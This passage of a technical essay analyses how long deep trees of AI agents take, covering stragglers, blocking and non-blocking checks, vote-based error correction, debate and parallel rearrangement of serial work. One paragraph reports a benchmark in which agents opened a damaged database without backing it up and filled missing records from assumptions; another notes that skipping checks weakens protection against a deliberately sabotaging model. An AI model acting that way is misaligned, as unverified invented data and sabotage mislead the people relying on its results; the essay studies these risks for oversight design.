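| 2 | 1.50 | 32 s |
| 10 | 2.93 | 50 s |
| 100 | 5.19 | 78 s |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 107 s |

44 calls are far too few to support the last two rows, but stragglers affect even small groups. Samanta and colleagues estimate that scoring five papers at once cuts a whole job from 154.8 seconds to 53.3, a speedup of 2.9. They calculated this from average latencies and left out queueing. The slowest of five such calls should take about 42 seconds, not the average of 25, so the job should take about 70 seconds, a speedup of 2.2.

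The gap between the fastest and slowest members can be larger in a team of agents that work for many minutes at a time than in a group of single calls.

### Stragglers in a deep tree

In a deep tree, a child may be slow because one of its own children was. The total delay depends on whether the system waits for a whole level to finish before starting the next.

The example tree without sibling chains has a fan-out of ten and a nesting depth of six. We measure time in mean latencies and assume that each node's time is exponentially distributed. We leave out the top node's own time because it is the same in every case. If every node instead took exactly the mean time, the six levels below the top would take 6.

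A system that finishes each level before starting the next must wait for the slowest of ten nodes, then the slowest of a hundred, and so on down to the slowest of a million. The total is H₁₀ + H₁₀₀ + … + H₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, or about 52. Such a system is simple to build, but a branch that finishes its part of a level sits idle until every other branch catches up.

A better system lets each node start as soon as its own parent has finished splitting the task. The tree then finishes when its slowest path from top to leaf does. A tree with fan-out b and nesting depth d has bᵈ paths, and the time for each path is the sum of d random node times. An average path takes d times the mean node time, but with a million paths some will be much slower.

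To find out how much slower, consider the chance that one particular path takes longer than γd, where γ is greater than 1. For any number θ between 0 and 1, this chance is at most (e^(−θγ) / (1 − θ))ᵈ. Choosing θ = 1 − 1/γ makes the limit as tight as possible and gives

chance that one path exceeds γd ≈ e^(−d(γ − 1 − ln γ))

Multiplying by the number of paths, which is e^(d ln b), gives the expected number of paths slower than γd. If γ − 1 − ln γ is less than ln b, that number grows with every level. If it is greater, the number shrinks towards zero. The slowest path should therefore lie near the value of γ at which the two are equal:

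γ − 1 − ln γ = ln b

The solution is about 2.68 for a fan-out of 2 and 4.89 for a fan-out of 10. Each extra level adds 4.89 mean latencies to the example tree, so six levels take about 29 mean latencies, compared with 52 for the system that waits for each level to finish.

Counting expected paths proves only that the slowest path is unlikely to be much slower than this. Paths share nodes, so the slow ones could all be concentrated in a few trees. The theory of branching random walks rules this out. *The maximum of a branching random walk with stretched exponential tails* (2020) defines such a walk as starting with a particle at zero, which splits into several. Each new particle moves a random distance from its parent's position and then splits in turn. If distance stands for time, the particle furthest to the right corresponds to the last leaf to finish.

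Bramson, Ding and Zeitouni (2014), in *Convergence in law of the maximum of nonlattice branching random walk*, credit the mathematician Kingman with the first proof that the furthest position, divided by the number of generations, settles to a constant. For exponential times that constant is γ. Their own theorem adds a correction, with θ again equal to 1 − 1/γ:

slowest path ≈ γd − (3 / 2θ) × ln d

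The remaining error is random but does not grow with depth. For the example tree, the correction is about 3.4, so 29 is too high and the true figure is probably nearer 26.

Stragglers delay wide trees more at each level, but wide trees have fewer levels. A tree with a fan-out of 2 needs 20 levels to reach a million leaves and takes about 54 mean latencies to first order, nearly twice as long as the tree with a fan-out of ten. Sibling chains reduce the relative effect of stragglers, because a chain's total time is the sum of many node times, and fast nodes partly offset slow ones.

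With AgentR's scoring times instead of pure exponentials, a tree of six levels with a fan-out of ten would take 2.5 minutes if node times did not vary. Slow nodes raise this to about 7.5 minutes if each node starts as soon as it can, and to 12 if the system waits for each level to finish before starting the next. This three- to fivefold slowdown is serious, but it is smaller than the difference between chains of two and chains of three in the same tree.

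All of this, including the linear growth that Kingman proved, assumes that the chance of a very long node time falls off fast enough. Suppose instead that the chance of a node taking longer than t falls as e^(−√t), which is much more gradual. The slowest of a million leaves would then take about 95 times the mean, more than three times as long as the entire tree in the exponential case. An agent that keeps repeating the same steps without noticing could produce times like these, so a deep tree needs a time limit for each node and a plan for nodes that reach it.

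### Sending the same request twice

One remedy for stragglers is to send the same request to two machines and use whichever answer arrives first. To save work, the sender can send the second copy only after the first has taken longer than 95% of requests normally do, which adds about 5% to the number of requests. In a Google benchmark that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, sending a second request after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th percentile latency from 1.8 seconds to 74 milliseconds, with only 2% more requests.

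Delaying the second copy works much less well for model calls like AgentR's. The 95th percentile for scoring a paper was 48.7 seconds, and the fastest call took 12.7 seconds, so a copy sent at the 95th percentile could not finish before about 61 seconds. The slowest original call took 58 seconds, so the copy would never have finished first. In the Google benchmark, a fresh request took very little time compared with the delay it replaced, but a fresh model call has to generate the whole answer again.

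The second copy would have to start at the same time as the first, which doubles the work. If the two copies' times are independent, the second copy halves the variable part of the latency. The expected wait for the slowest of ten scoring calls falls from 50 seconds to 31, and ten copies of each call would cut it to about 16. Six levels with a fan-out of ten would take about 4.4 minutes with two copies of every node, instead of 7.5. Extra machines do shorten the critical path here, but they can't reduce any call below the minimum of 12.7 seconds.

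Running a second copy of a slow call helps if the first landed on a busy machine or happened to start a long line of reasoning. If the paper is hard to assess, both copies will be slow. Splitting the hard piece further might help, but somebody has to notice that it is hard before the deadline passes.

Model calls also differ from reads of stored data because two copies of the same call can return different answers. Latency rises with the number of tokens, so a parent that always takes the first reply will tend to get the shorter one, which may have less reasoning behind it.

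## What checking adds to the path

Checking the pieces, the usual reason for splitting a task, takes time too. If no step may use a result until it has passed, the checks lie on the critical path. Suppose somebody spends five minutes checking every result in the example tree before the next step begins, and then checks the final answer. The span grows by five minutes for every node on the critical path:

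| Subtasks in each chain (k) | Nodes on the critical path | Span without checks | Span with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 46 minutes | 81 minutes |
| 2 | 127 | 17 hours | 27.6 hours |
| 3 | 1,093 | 6.6 days | 10.4 days |

The checks also add 10.6 years to the work. This hardly matters if models do the checking and there are enough machines. If a person must approve each result, a thousand people working without a break would need at least 3.9 days to check all 1.1 million, even in the tree with a span of 81 minutes.

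These figures assume that every result passes. Suppose instead that the checks reject one result in ten at random, and rejected work has to be redone and rechecked. If a rejection at a higher node means repeating only that node's own splitting and combining, the tree with chains of three takes about 11.5 days on average, ignoring stragglers. If it also means repeating everything beneath the node, the tree takes about 20.9 days, because a fault at any level can send the work back to the leaves. Retries therefore take much less time when each check covers one small step.

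### Voting on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this approach to its limit in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, gives each model call a single step and checks that step by asking for it several times and comparing the answers.

They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. The player moves one disk at a time and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as disks were added. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong is likely to fail within about a hundred moves.

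In MAKER, each call receives a general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which become inputs to the next call. No call receives the reasoning behind earlier moves, so a long history cannot degrade its output.

For each step, MAKER keeps collecting answers until one has k more votes than any other. If k is 3, three matching answers settle the step immediately. If one of the first three differs, the majority answer needs at least two more votes, to lead by four to one. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers are the same. The chance that the correct answer wins is then

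1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p is 99%, a margin of three votes gives one wrong step in about 970,000, so the chance of getting all 1,048,575 of the puzzle's moves right is only 34%. A margin of four raises that chance to 99%.

To complete s steps without error with probability t, the required margin is approximately

k ≈ ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up to a whole number. The margin grows only as the logarithm of s. At 99% accuracy, making a task a thousand times longer adds about 1.5 votes to it. A step needs about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, so the total cost grows as s ln s. Meyerson and colleagues point out that the votes on one step can run in parallel, in which case the time grows only in proportion to s. Extra machines can therefore make a long chain reliable at little cost in time, but the chain stays as long as it was.

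Giving each call more steps makes voting much less efficient, because two answers count as agreeing only if every step matches. At 99% accuracy per step, a usable vote takes 2.7 times as much computation per step when a call handles 100 steps as when it handles one, and nearly 23,000 times as much when it handles 1,000.

MAKER also discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and samples again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average much, but they tended to go wrong on the same steps, and voting cannot correct an error that most of the votes share. The token limit also limits the time each call takes, which helps with stragglers.

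For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason privately before answering. They estimated that it would be cheaper for this job than more capable reasoning models. With a margin of three, MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right. Nearly all steps needed only a few votes, though one took 18.

### How long a million steps take

If each of those moves had to wait for the one before, the run would take 24 days at two seconds per move and 61 days at five. Five seconds is realistic for a model writing 50 tokens per second, since one of the shortest answers in the run was 256 tokens long. At 1,000 tokens per second, the run would still take 3.1 days with answers of that length. Disagreements between voters would add little, because with one answer in a thousand wrong, about three steps in a thousand would need more than the first three votes.

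Meyerson and colleagues do not report how long the run took or whether it made the moves one after another. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose lab led the work, describes the moves as dependent steps. MAKER's algorithm, as written, also runs in order, because each winning answer supplies the position for the next call.

However, the researchers did not need to wait for those answers, because they already knew the solution and could work out the correct position before every move. In preliminary tests of error rates, they used this knowledge to request answers for many steps at once. Their account of the full run suggests that they did the same there. They report the results in rounds of voting across the whole puzzle, with the number of steps still undecided after each round, and they allowed longer answers in the first two rounds to study them. They could still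 have run the steps in order, but this is less likely.

The finding about accuracy holds either way. If the winning answer to every step is right given the correct starting position, the answers form the same solution as running the steps in order. But the run is not evidence that a system can complete a million dependent steps quickly. In most useful tasks, nobody knows the intermediate states in advance, because finding them is the purpose of the work. The steps of such a task would have to run in order, which would take weeks at these speeds.

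Most tasks also require working out a strategy, which MAKER received in its prompt. Meyerson and colleagues tried a more general version in which models split a problem in two, solve the parts and combine the answers, voting at each stage. This version multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% on six-digit numbers. Every node above the leaves has four stages that must run in order: proposing ways to split the problem, voting on them, proposing combined answers and voting on those. Without voting there would be only two stages, so if each stage takes about as long, voting roughly doubles the time such a node spends on its own work, even with unlimited machines.

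### When the votes agree on a mistake

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one on every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested a similar system on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. With 11 pieces on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with voting and 14% without. With 12 pieces on each side, which takes only 168 moves, it succeeded in 16% of runs with voting.

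The model got most moves right almost every time, but on a few hard ones it was wrong more than half the time. On those moves, more voting makes a wrong result more likely. If the right answer has a 40% chance on each vote and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, the right one wins 23% of the time when the winner must lead by three votes and less than 2% when it must lead by ten.

Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its first votes disagreed, since a bad move may lead to an obvious contradiction later. This raised success to 100% with 11 pieces and 56% with 12. The longer answers delay only the steps where voters disagree, but the extra check never starts if every voter makes the same mistake. Different models found different moves hard, so a mixed group of voters might do better, but the step would then take as long as the slowest model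 whose vote it needed.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) shows that shared failures set a minimum error rate that adding more votes cannot lower. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures affect every sample. The error rate would then be at least 0.1%, or about a thousand wrong moves in the 20-disk puzzle. GPT-4.1 mini did far better, with no step wrong in both of two independent runs on 10,000 random steps. But a designer cannot assume that errors on an unfamiliar task will be as independent.

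### Checks that run while work continues

A check is blocking if later steps must wait for its verdict. In *VReAct* (2026), for example, a separate component checks each result, and a controller stops the agent from continuing after a rejection. Blocking checks can be very slow. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods in which models criticise an answer, debate it or generate several alternatives, and found that a single check could increase latency up to 28.9 times, which would make a 40-second node take about 19 minutes.

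A non-blocking check runs in the background while later steps go ahead with the unchecked result. If the check fails, the system discards whatever depended on that result and goes back. Suppose each step in a chain takes time w, each check takes v, and a fraction q of results fail and need redoing. The average time per step is

blocking: (w + v) / (1 − q)

non-blocking: (w + qv) / (1 − q)

With ten-minute steps, five-minute checks and one failure in ten, each step takes an average of 16.7 minutes with blocking checks and 11.7 with non-blocking ones. When a non-blocking check finds a failure, the computing done during the check is wasted, but the delay is no longer than with a blocking check, because the chain would have waited for that check anyway. If every result passes, non-blocking checks add only five minutes to the example tree, for the check on the final answer, while blocking checks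 would add 3.8 days with chains of three.

Far more work can go to waste in a tree than in a chain. If each of a parent's ten children has a one-in-ten chance of failing its check, the chance that at least one fails is 65%, so a parent that combines unchecked answers will usually have to combine them again. A slow check near the top is worse. If checking how the whole task was split takes a day, the tree without sibling chains will finish long before the check does, and a rejection could waste 20 years of work. The answers in that tree would cost about $56,000 at the prices given earlier, which someone with an urgent task might gladly risk.

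Sherlock, a system by Ro and colleagues, continues working while a check runs. If the check revises an answer, Sherlock goes back only if the new version differs from the old one by more than a set amount. In tasks involving instructions, code and mathematics, 60% to 80% or more of the checked answers typically matched the originals. For some checks on tasks that used tools, only 10% to 13% matched, so work done ahead of those checks would usually be wasted. Sherlock took up to 48.7% less time than the same system with blocking checks.

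Checking fewer nodes also saves time. Ro and colleagues inserted faults into more than 100 workflows and found that errors in the last node did the most damage to the final answer, followed by errors in the first. Later steps often corrected mistakes made in between. Nodes that combined many inputs were also more vulnerable. In the example tree with chains of three, limiting blocking checks to the higher nodes would reduce the span from 10.4 days to 7.8. But these experiments simulated ordinary mistakes. If the checks are meant to guard against a model that might deliberately sabotage the work, skipping a million leaves gives up much of the safety the tree was supposed to provide.

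Non-blocking checks have the same weakness when a step does something irreversible, because a system cannot recall a payment or restore a file it never copied. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests agents that receive reports from helpers while they work. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 each recovered a damaged database when the helpers' reports arrived together. When the reports arrived one by one, both agents opened the database before any arrived, without first backing up or decoding an encrypted log, and then filled in the missing records from assumptions. The results had all 11 entries but at least one wrong value. Two runs cannot establish how common this is, but they show why steps with lasting effects need blocking checks even when the rest of the tree does not.

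### Debating one path

Debate greatly reduces the number of results a judge has to check. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who is right. In a task tree, one debater defends the final answer by setting out the sub-answers it rests on. The other picks the sub-answer it considers wrong, and the defender breaks that down in the same way. They continue until they reach a leaf that the judge can check directly.

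In the example tree, the judge checks one leaf instead of 1.1 million results. The debaters still need a round for each of the six levels, because the challenger cannot choose a sub-answer before seeing it. If each message takes 40 seconds, the twelve messages take eight minutes, and the judge's check takes another five. The total of 13 minutes is well under the 35 minutes that blocking checks add to the tree without sibling chains.

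*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves results of this kind for circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations that each take two inputs. If the debaters take turns choosing which input to follow down, the judge needs to read at most one bit more than the number of levels in the circuit. In an alternative called cross-examination, one debater writes out the result of every operation and the other points straight to a mistake. The judge then reads about log₂(m) + 3 bits for a circuit with m operations.

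Cross-examination doesn't need a round for each level, but the defender has to write far more. In a finished task tree, the intermediate answers already exist, so the defender would have little left to write. The challenger would have to find an error among 1.1 million answers, which many machines could do in parallel. Naming the faulty node takes 21 bits, and the judge can then compare that node's answer with the ten answers it was based on.

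Theorists have mostly tried to reduce the judge's time rather than elapsed time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits that the judge reads and set no limit on the length of the debate, while *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts the questions put to human judgement. Cutting rounds can also limit what a debate can settle. In theory, according to the original proposal, a judge needs to check only a single answer to settle problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, provided both sides play perfectly. Real debaters make mistakes, and if the challenger overlooks the faulty branch, the judge never sees it.

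A debate about the final answer is also a very late check. With chains of three, an error in one of the first leaves might mean repeating most of the 6.6 days of work that followed. The debaters could instead argue about every result before the next step uses it, but each node on the critical path would then wait for its own debate. With 40-second messages and a five-minute check at the end of each debate, the whole task would take 10.9 days, half a day longer than if the judge checked each result without a debate.

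## Which deep trees can be flattened

The spans so far treat the length of each chain as fixed. Sometimes a designer can rearrange a job to make its longest chain much shorter, so that a task that seemed to need weeks takes minutes on enough machines. The simplest example is multiplying a list of numbers.

### Products and running totals

Multiplying eight numbers from left to right takes seven multiplications, and each after the first needs the previous result. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* (Limaye and Husfeldt, 2026) describes the parallel alternative, which is to multiply the numbers in pairs simultaneously and repeat with the results until one number remains. Eight numbers take three rounds. For 1,048,576 (2²⁰) numbers, the longest chain of dependent multiplications shrinks from 1,048,575 to 20, although the total number of multiplications stays the same.

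This works because multiplication is associative, meaning that (a × b) × c equals a × (b × c). Adding numbers, finding the largest number and joining pieces of text in order are associative too. Subtraction isn't, since (9 − 4) − 3 is 2 and 9 − (4 − 3) is 8, but a programmer can add negative numbers instead.

People often need every intermediate result as well, such as an account's balance at the end of each day. The parallel prefix method produces them all in about the same number of rounds. In the first round, every position adds the number one place to its left. In the second it adds the value two places to its left, then four, and so on, always using the values from the end of the previous round. After three rounds each position holds the total of up to eight numbers, and after twenty rounds the total of up to 2²⁰. This version performs about 20 million additions for a million numbers.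 Another version needs only about two million additions but takes twice as many rounds.

### Steps whose input is still unknown

Interest seems to spoil this, because each year's interest depends on the balance the year before. But suppose a year multiplies the balance x by a and then adds a deposit b. Two such years in a row give

a₂(a₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)x + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

For example, doubling a balance and adding 3, then multiplying by 5 and adding 1, has the same effect as multiplying by 10 and adding 16. A helper can work this out without knowing the opening balance. The summary is two numbers however many years a helper combines, so a million years also take only about 20 rounds.

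Brent applied the same idea to arithmetic expressions in the 1974 paper that contains his scheduling bound. An expression can have brackets nested thousands deep, but if only one number x in it is unknown, the whole expression simplifies to (ax + b)/(cx + d). Brent's method picks a medium-sized piece of the expression. Some processors evaluate that piece while others treat its value as x and work out a, b, c and d for the rest of the expression, and a last step combines the results. Repeating this within each part lets the processors evaluate any expression that adds, multiplies and divides n numbers in about 4 log₂ n steps. For a million numbers, that is about 80 steps, even if working outwards from the innermost bracket would take a million.

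Tree contraction gets a similar result without choosing the pieces in advance. Each round applies two operations across the tree. It folds finished leaves into their parents, and where several nodes in a row each lack only one input, it merges neighbouring nodes into a single summary. Every round removes at least a fixed share of the nodes, so the number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of the tree's size.

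All these methods work only if a helper can summarise what a step does before its input arrives, and if the summary stays small as steps combine. A step that squares its input and adds 1 doesn't meet the second condition, because two such steps turn x into x⁴ + 2x² + 2, and twenty turn it into a polynomial of degree 1,048,576. A helper could compute that polynomial in advance, but this would take far more effort than running the twenty steps.

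A step with few possible inputs always meets the condition, whatever it computes. Suppose each step in a chain receives one of ten possible messages and passes on one of ten. Ten workers per step can prepare a table of the replies to all ten messages. Looking up each result from one table in the next combines the two tables into one. A chain of a million steps then takes as long as one step plus 20 rounds of lookups, for about ten times the work.

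### Whether a model's answer qualifies

Language models receive and return text, which can vary far more than this. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, and someone with many machines could prepare for all of them. Thirty have more than a billion, and a page of free text has too many possible versions to cover. The table method therefore works only if a parent tightly restricts what its children pass to one another.

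Other subtasks qualify because their answers combine associatively, meaning that a parent can merge them in any grouping. For example, workers can split up 2,000 papers to count how many mention a side effect, or search separate files for bugs. Summarising a detective novel this way is riskier, because a worker who reads chapter 12 without having read chapter 3 may leave out a remark that contradicts an alibi. To be safe, the worker would have to record everything that might matter given any possible earlier chapter, which could be nearly the whole text.

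Work that changes its surroundings is even harder to flatten. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (Keiblinger, 2025) argues that software agents often face this problem, because they see only part of a system at a time and their commands have side effects that may not appear on screen. One test used a list of instructions that might skip ahead depending on earlier results, so nobody could tell whether an instruction would run until the previous one had finished. As the chains of dependent steps got longer, the accuracy of Transformers, the design behind most language models, fell sharply. A small network of an older type, which processes its input strictly in order, handled much longer chains.

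That experiment tested how well networks keep track of a chain, not whether a team could shorten it. Models that write out their reasoning also get extra serial steps, and Keiblinger's claim that agents will eventually hit a critical length is partly conjecture. But the agent is still a good example. It can read a program's current files instead of reconstructing the program's state, but those files don't exist in that state until the earlier edits are complete. Two edits can safely be made at the same time if they affect unrelated parts of the program, but if the second repairs whatever the first breaks, nobody can summarise it in advance.

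### Fixing the interfaces

A designer can also break a chain by deciding in advance what one step will pass to the next. The later step then has its input from the start, whether or not anyone can summarise the earlier one.

In the Towers of Hanoi, the parts of every split can be solved in parallel. To move 20 disks, a player moves the top 19 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the 19 on top of it. The rules fix the position before and after each of these three parts, so three workers can start at once. The two workers with 19 disks split their parts the same way, and so on down to single disks. The critical path has 20 nodes, 19 that split a problem and one that makes a move, while working serially takes 1,048,575 moves, each dependent on the last. At five seconds per node or move, the parallel method takes 100 seconds plus the time to put the moves in order, and the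 serial method takes 61 days.

Mathematicians do something similar when they state lemmas before proving them. In Vaniver's example, someone sees that lemmas A, B and C would prove a conjecture. A worker who needs lemma A to prove lemma C can assume A and start before anybody has proved it. If A turns out to be false, the proof of C may be worthless.

In the example tree with chains of three, suppose every parent specifies one of the two handovers in each chain in advance. Each chain then shrinks to two steps, which cuts the span from 6.6 days to 17 hours, or to 27.5 hours if writing the specification adds ten minutes to every higher node. Whoever writes the specification has to know what the earlier step can deliver. That is often realistic in engineering, where one team can agree to supply a part of a certain size, but much less so in research.

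### Guessing the midpoints

If nobody knows the right handover, a system can try several at once, using the recursion from Savitch's theorem, a 1970 result about how much memory a search needs. A process can get from state A to state B in T steps exactly when it can get from A to some midpoint M in T/2 steps and from M to B in another T/2. Different workers can test all the candidate midpoints at the same time, and each half splits again in the same way. After log₂ T levels, or 20 levels for a chain of 2²⁰ steps, each piece is a single step that a worker can check directly.

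This approach is feasible only if the choice can already be narrowed down to very few candidates for each midpoint. With ten candidates per midpoint, each question leads to twenty smaller ones, so 20 levels produce 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, leaf checks for a chain of about a million steps. A billion machines that each made a thousand checks a second would need more than three million years. With two candidates per midpoint, there would be about 10¹² checks, which the same machines could finish in about a second.

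Much of the work is needed because the candidates at each level depend on the guesses above them. If someone instead lists ten possible states for every point in the chain before the work begins, each step needs only 100 checks, one for each pairing of a state with a possible next state, or about 100 million in total. Workers can combine the results in 20 rounds, much as they combine tables. However, someone has to write the million or so lists without having done any of the work, and every list has to include the right state for its point. That might be possible when the state is the position of a game piece that can stand on only ten squares, but probably not when it is a half-finished research project.

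### Problems that seem to be inherently serial

For some problems, theorists suspect that no rearrangement helps much. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The class NC contains those that parallel computers can solve far faster. Limaye and Husfeldt define NC as the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size.

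Every problem in NC is also in P. The problems in P that seem hardest to parallelise are called P-complete. If anyone found an NC algorithm for one of them, every problem in P would have one. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a network of AND, OR and NOT gates from given inputs. Evaluating the gates in order is easy, but an NC algorithm would need a shortcut for every circuit.

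Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NC), but nobody seems to have proved it, even in 2026, when AI systems settled many old questions in the field. Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, explains that the more famous conjecture P ≠ NP is so difficult because a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including ones nobody has imagined. A proof that P ≠ NC would have to do the same for parallel algorithms. AI systems did prove a separation in November for circuits that only add and multiply, but Fortnow writes that the result offers no technique for separating the traditional classes. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, noted that P ≠ NP was missing from the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October.

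Expert belief is weaker evidence than it used to be, because AI systems refuted three widely believed assumptions about the difficulty of particular problems that same month. In one case the improvement was tiny, from n² steps to n^1.9992. P = NC would be a far greater surprise, because it would give every problem in P a fast parallel algorithm.

A long chain of steps in the familiar method is also poor evidence that the problem itself is serial. Suppose a manager wants to know whether every worker can have a different job that they are qualified for. The standard algorithms improve the assignment one worker at a time, and each improvement depends on all the previous ones. Another method replaces every suitable pairing in a table with a random number and calculates the table's determinant, a single number that parallel computers can find quickly. A nonzero result proves that a full assignment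 exists, while zero means that there probably isn't one. In June 2026, five researchers removed the need for random numbers, which proved that the problem is in NC.

Membership in NC may not make much difference in practice. The complexity theorist Eric Allender, commenting on Limaye and Husfeldt's post, did not think that an NC algorithm implies a faster program. For an input of a million items, log₂ n is about 20, so an algorithm that takes (log n)⁵ steps would need about 3.2 million. It would count as fast in theory, but working through the items one by one would be quicker.

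### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, apply this theory to machine learning. They argue that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and decision-making, requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. They compare an easy Sudoku, in which a player can fill many squares independently, with a hard one in which every square depends on others. The two may take the same total effort, but extra helpers speed up only the easy one.

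Liu and colleagues' clearest example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that all update at once according to eight rules. With a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation, so predicting a distant row in general means working out the rows in between. The same holds for colliding billiard balls, because someone could arrange the balls and walls to act as a computer. They also prove that in certain decision problems, even an approximately optimal strategy needs serial computation. All these results assume that P contains inherently serial problems.

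The case that mathematical questions are serial is weaker. Liu and colleagues observe that a school problem is a network of calculations, much like the circuit value problem. But if the solution uses each intermediate result only once, the network is a tree, and Brent's method can flatten it. School problems are also short. The similarity suggests that some mathematical questions are serial, but it doesn't show that typical ones are.

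Liu and colleagues state two limits to their argument. First, it concerns the worst case, so a parallel algorithm may handle most examples that arise in practice. Second, an approximate answer may be good enough and easier to compute in parallel. In reinforcement learning, for instance, programmers sometimes look only a limited number of steps ahead, which shortens the chain and still gives useful results.

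Both limits matter a great deal for an urgent task, because the people doing it need to solve only one particular problem. Inherently serial problems can also allow large speedups that fall short of NC. At five seconds per step, cutting a chain from a million steps to a thousand would reduce the time from 58 days to 83 minutes, and P-completeness doesn't rule that out.

However, the theory describes the best possible arrangement, and designers can use only the ones they know. Theorists have worked on matching problems for more than five decades. AI may now find such methods sooner. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's model solved about a tenth of the roughly 4,000 open problems it tried, averaging about three hours of heavy computing per solved problem. A designer could therefore make the search for a flatter tree the first subtask, but everything that depends on the new arrangement would have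 to wait until the search finished.

For problems thought to lie outside P, the main obstacle is the total amount of computation rather than seriality. Liu and colleagues point out that this total grows exponentially, so even a short critical path would help little.

### One long chain of thought or many short ones

Within a single node, a model can write one long chain of thought (the reasoning it produces before answering), or several copies can write short ones at the same time and vote.

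In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote among many short ones. The model is given a network with two separate parts and has to decide which of two destinations is connected to the starting point. They prove that one chain of polynomial length can solve every such puzzle, while a majority vote among polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin toss. The proof applies to Transformers with a fixed number of layers and relies on an unproved assumption from complexity theory.

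A second theorem covers two separate paths of length L with scrambled labels. If a chain of thought can only look up the neighbours of one point at a time, and makes at most (L − 2)/2 lookups, it is right exactly half the time. Voting across many such chains doesn't improve on that, because none of the chains contains useful information. Mirtaheri and colleagues support the assumption about lookups with experiments but do not prove it.

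They also trained small models on networks in which every junction offers a short route, a long route and a dead end. A model that had learned to explore and turn back solved all the puzzles with five junctions. One that had learned only from examples of the shortest route never produced a valid path in a single attempt. When the researchers sampled many attempts on smaller networks, its success rate matched the chance of guessing every turn correctly, which for five junctions is 1 in 768. At that rate, about 3,500 attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one success, which is a practical number to run. But each extra junction quadruples the number, and 20 junctions would need nearly four trillion attempts. A successful attempt still has to list every point on the shortest route, so running attempts in parallel saves only the time spent on wrong turns.

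The short chains fail largely because they work in isolation. In the network with two paths, suppose that one worker handles each direction of every link and records which link a traveller would take next. In each later round, every worker asks the worker for the recorded link what it has recorded, and records that answer instead. The distance each worker can look ahead doubles every round, so together they can follow a path of a million links in 20 rounds. The same method makes it possible to summarise two years' interest before anyone knows the opening balance. Nodes in a task tree can pass results through their parents, so these theorems about isolated chains do not show that a tree would be slow.

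Tests on more ordinary problems give mixed results. Liu and colleagues report that on four sets of mathematics problems, a model trained to reason for a chosen length did better with one long chain than with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested tasks that require carrying out many steps in a row. Voting among answers that Google's Gemma 3 models gave without written reasoning helped only marginally, while reasoning with the same number of tokens helped much more.

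In other experiments, parallel attempts did better. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave models 16,000 tokens for each mathematics problem. Splitting these among parallel attempts produced about 22% higher accuracy than adding the word "Wait" to make a single attempt continue. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compared ten fresh solutions with up to 40 rounds in which a model revised its own answer. For the same number of tokens, the fresh solutions were much more likely to include a correct one, though it would still have to be identified. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), no earlier work had shown that ordinary models answer better by building on their previous answers than by starting afresh. The paper argues that they tend to get stuck repeating the same answers.

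These findings conflict less than they seem. The experiments that favour parallel attempts mostly made a model continue after it had finished, which adds tokens without necessarily adding useful steps. Long chains do best where a model can't reach an answer without the extra steps. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave their network puzzle to three larger models, which needed about a thousand tokens to do better than chance, and voting became useful only beyond that point.

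Most of these comparisons also hold the number of tokens constant, but people with an urgent task care more about time. At 50 tokens per second, one chain of 16,000 tokens takes more than five minutes, while eight parallel chains of 2,000 tokens take 40 seconds. A designer who can buy as many tokens as necessary should therefore find the shortest chain that avoids a collapse in accuracy, and run as many chains of that length as are useful.

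## Working ahead of the critical path

Some chains cannot be rearranged, but spare machines can still work on later steps while such a chain runs. This is difficult because the inputs to those steps are not yet known.

### Guessing the next input

Speculation means starting a step on a guessed input before the true input is known. Suppose a system has the true input for the next step in a chain. A fast model that uses little compute guesses that step's answer, then the answer to the step after it, and so on for k steps. (Here k is the number of steps run ahead, not the length of a sibling chain.) The system then runs k + 1 steps at the same time, one on the true input and k on guesses.

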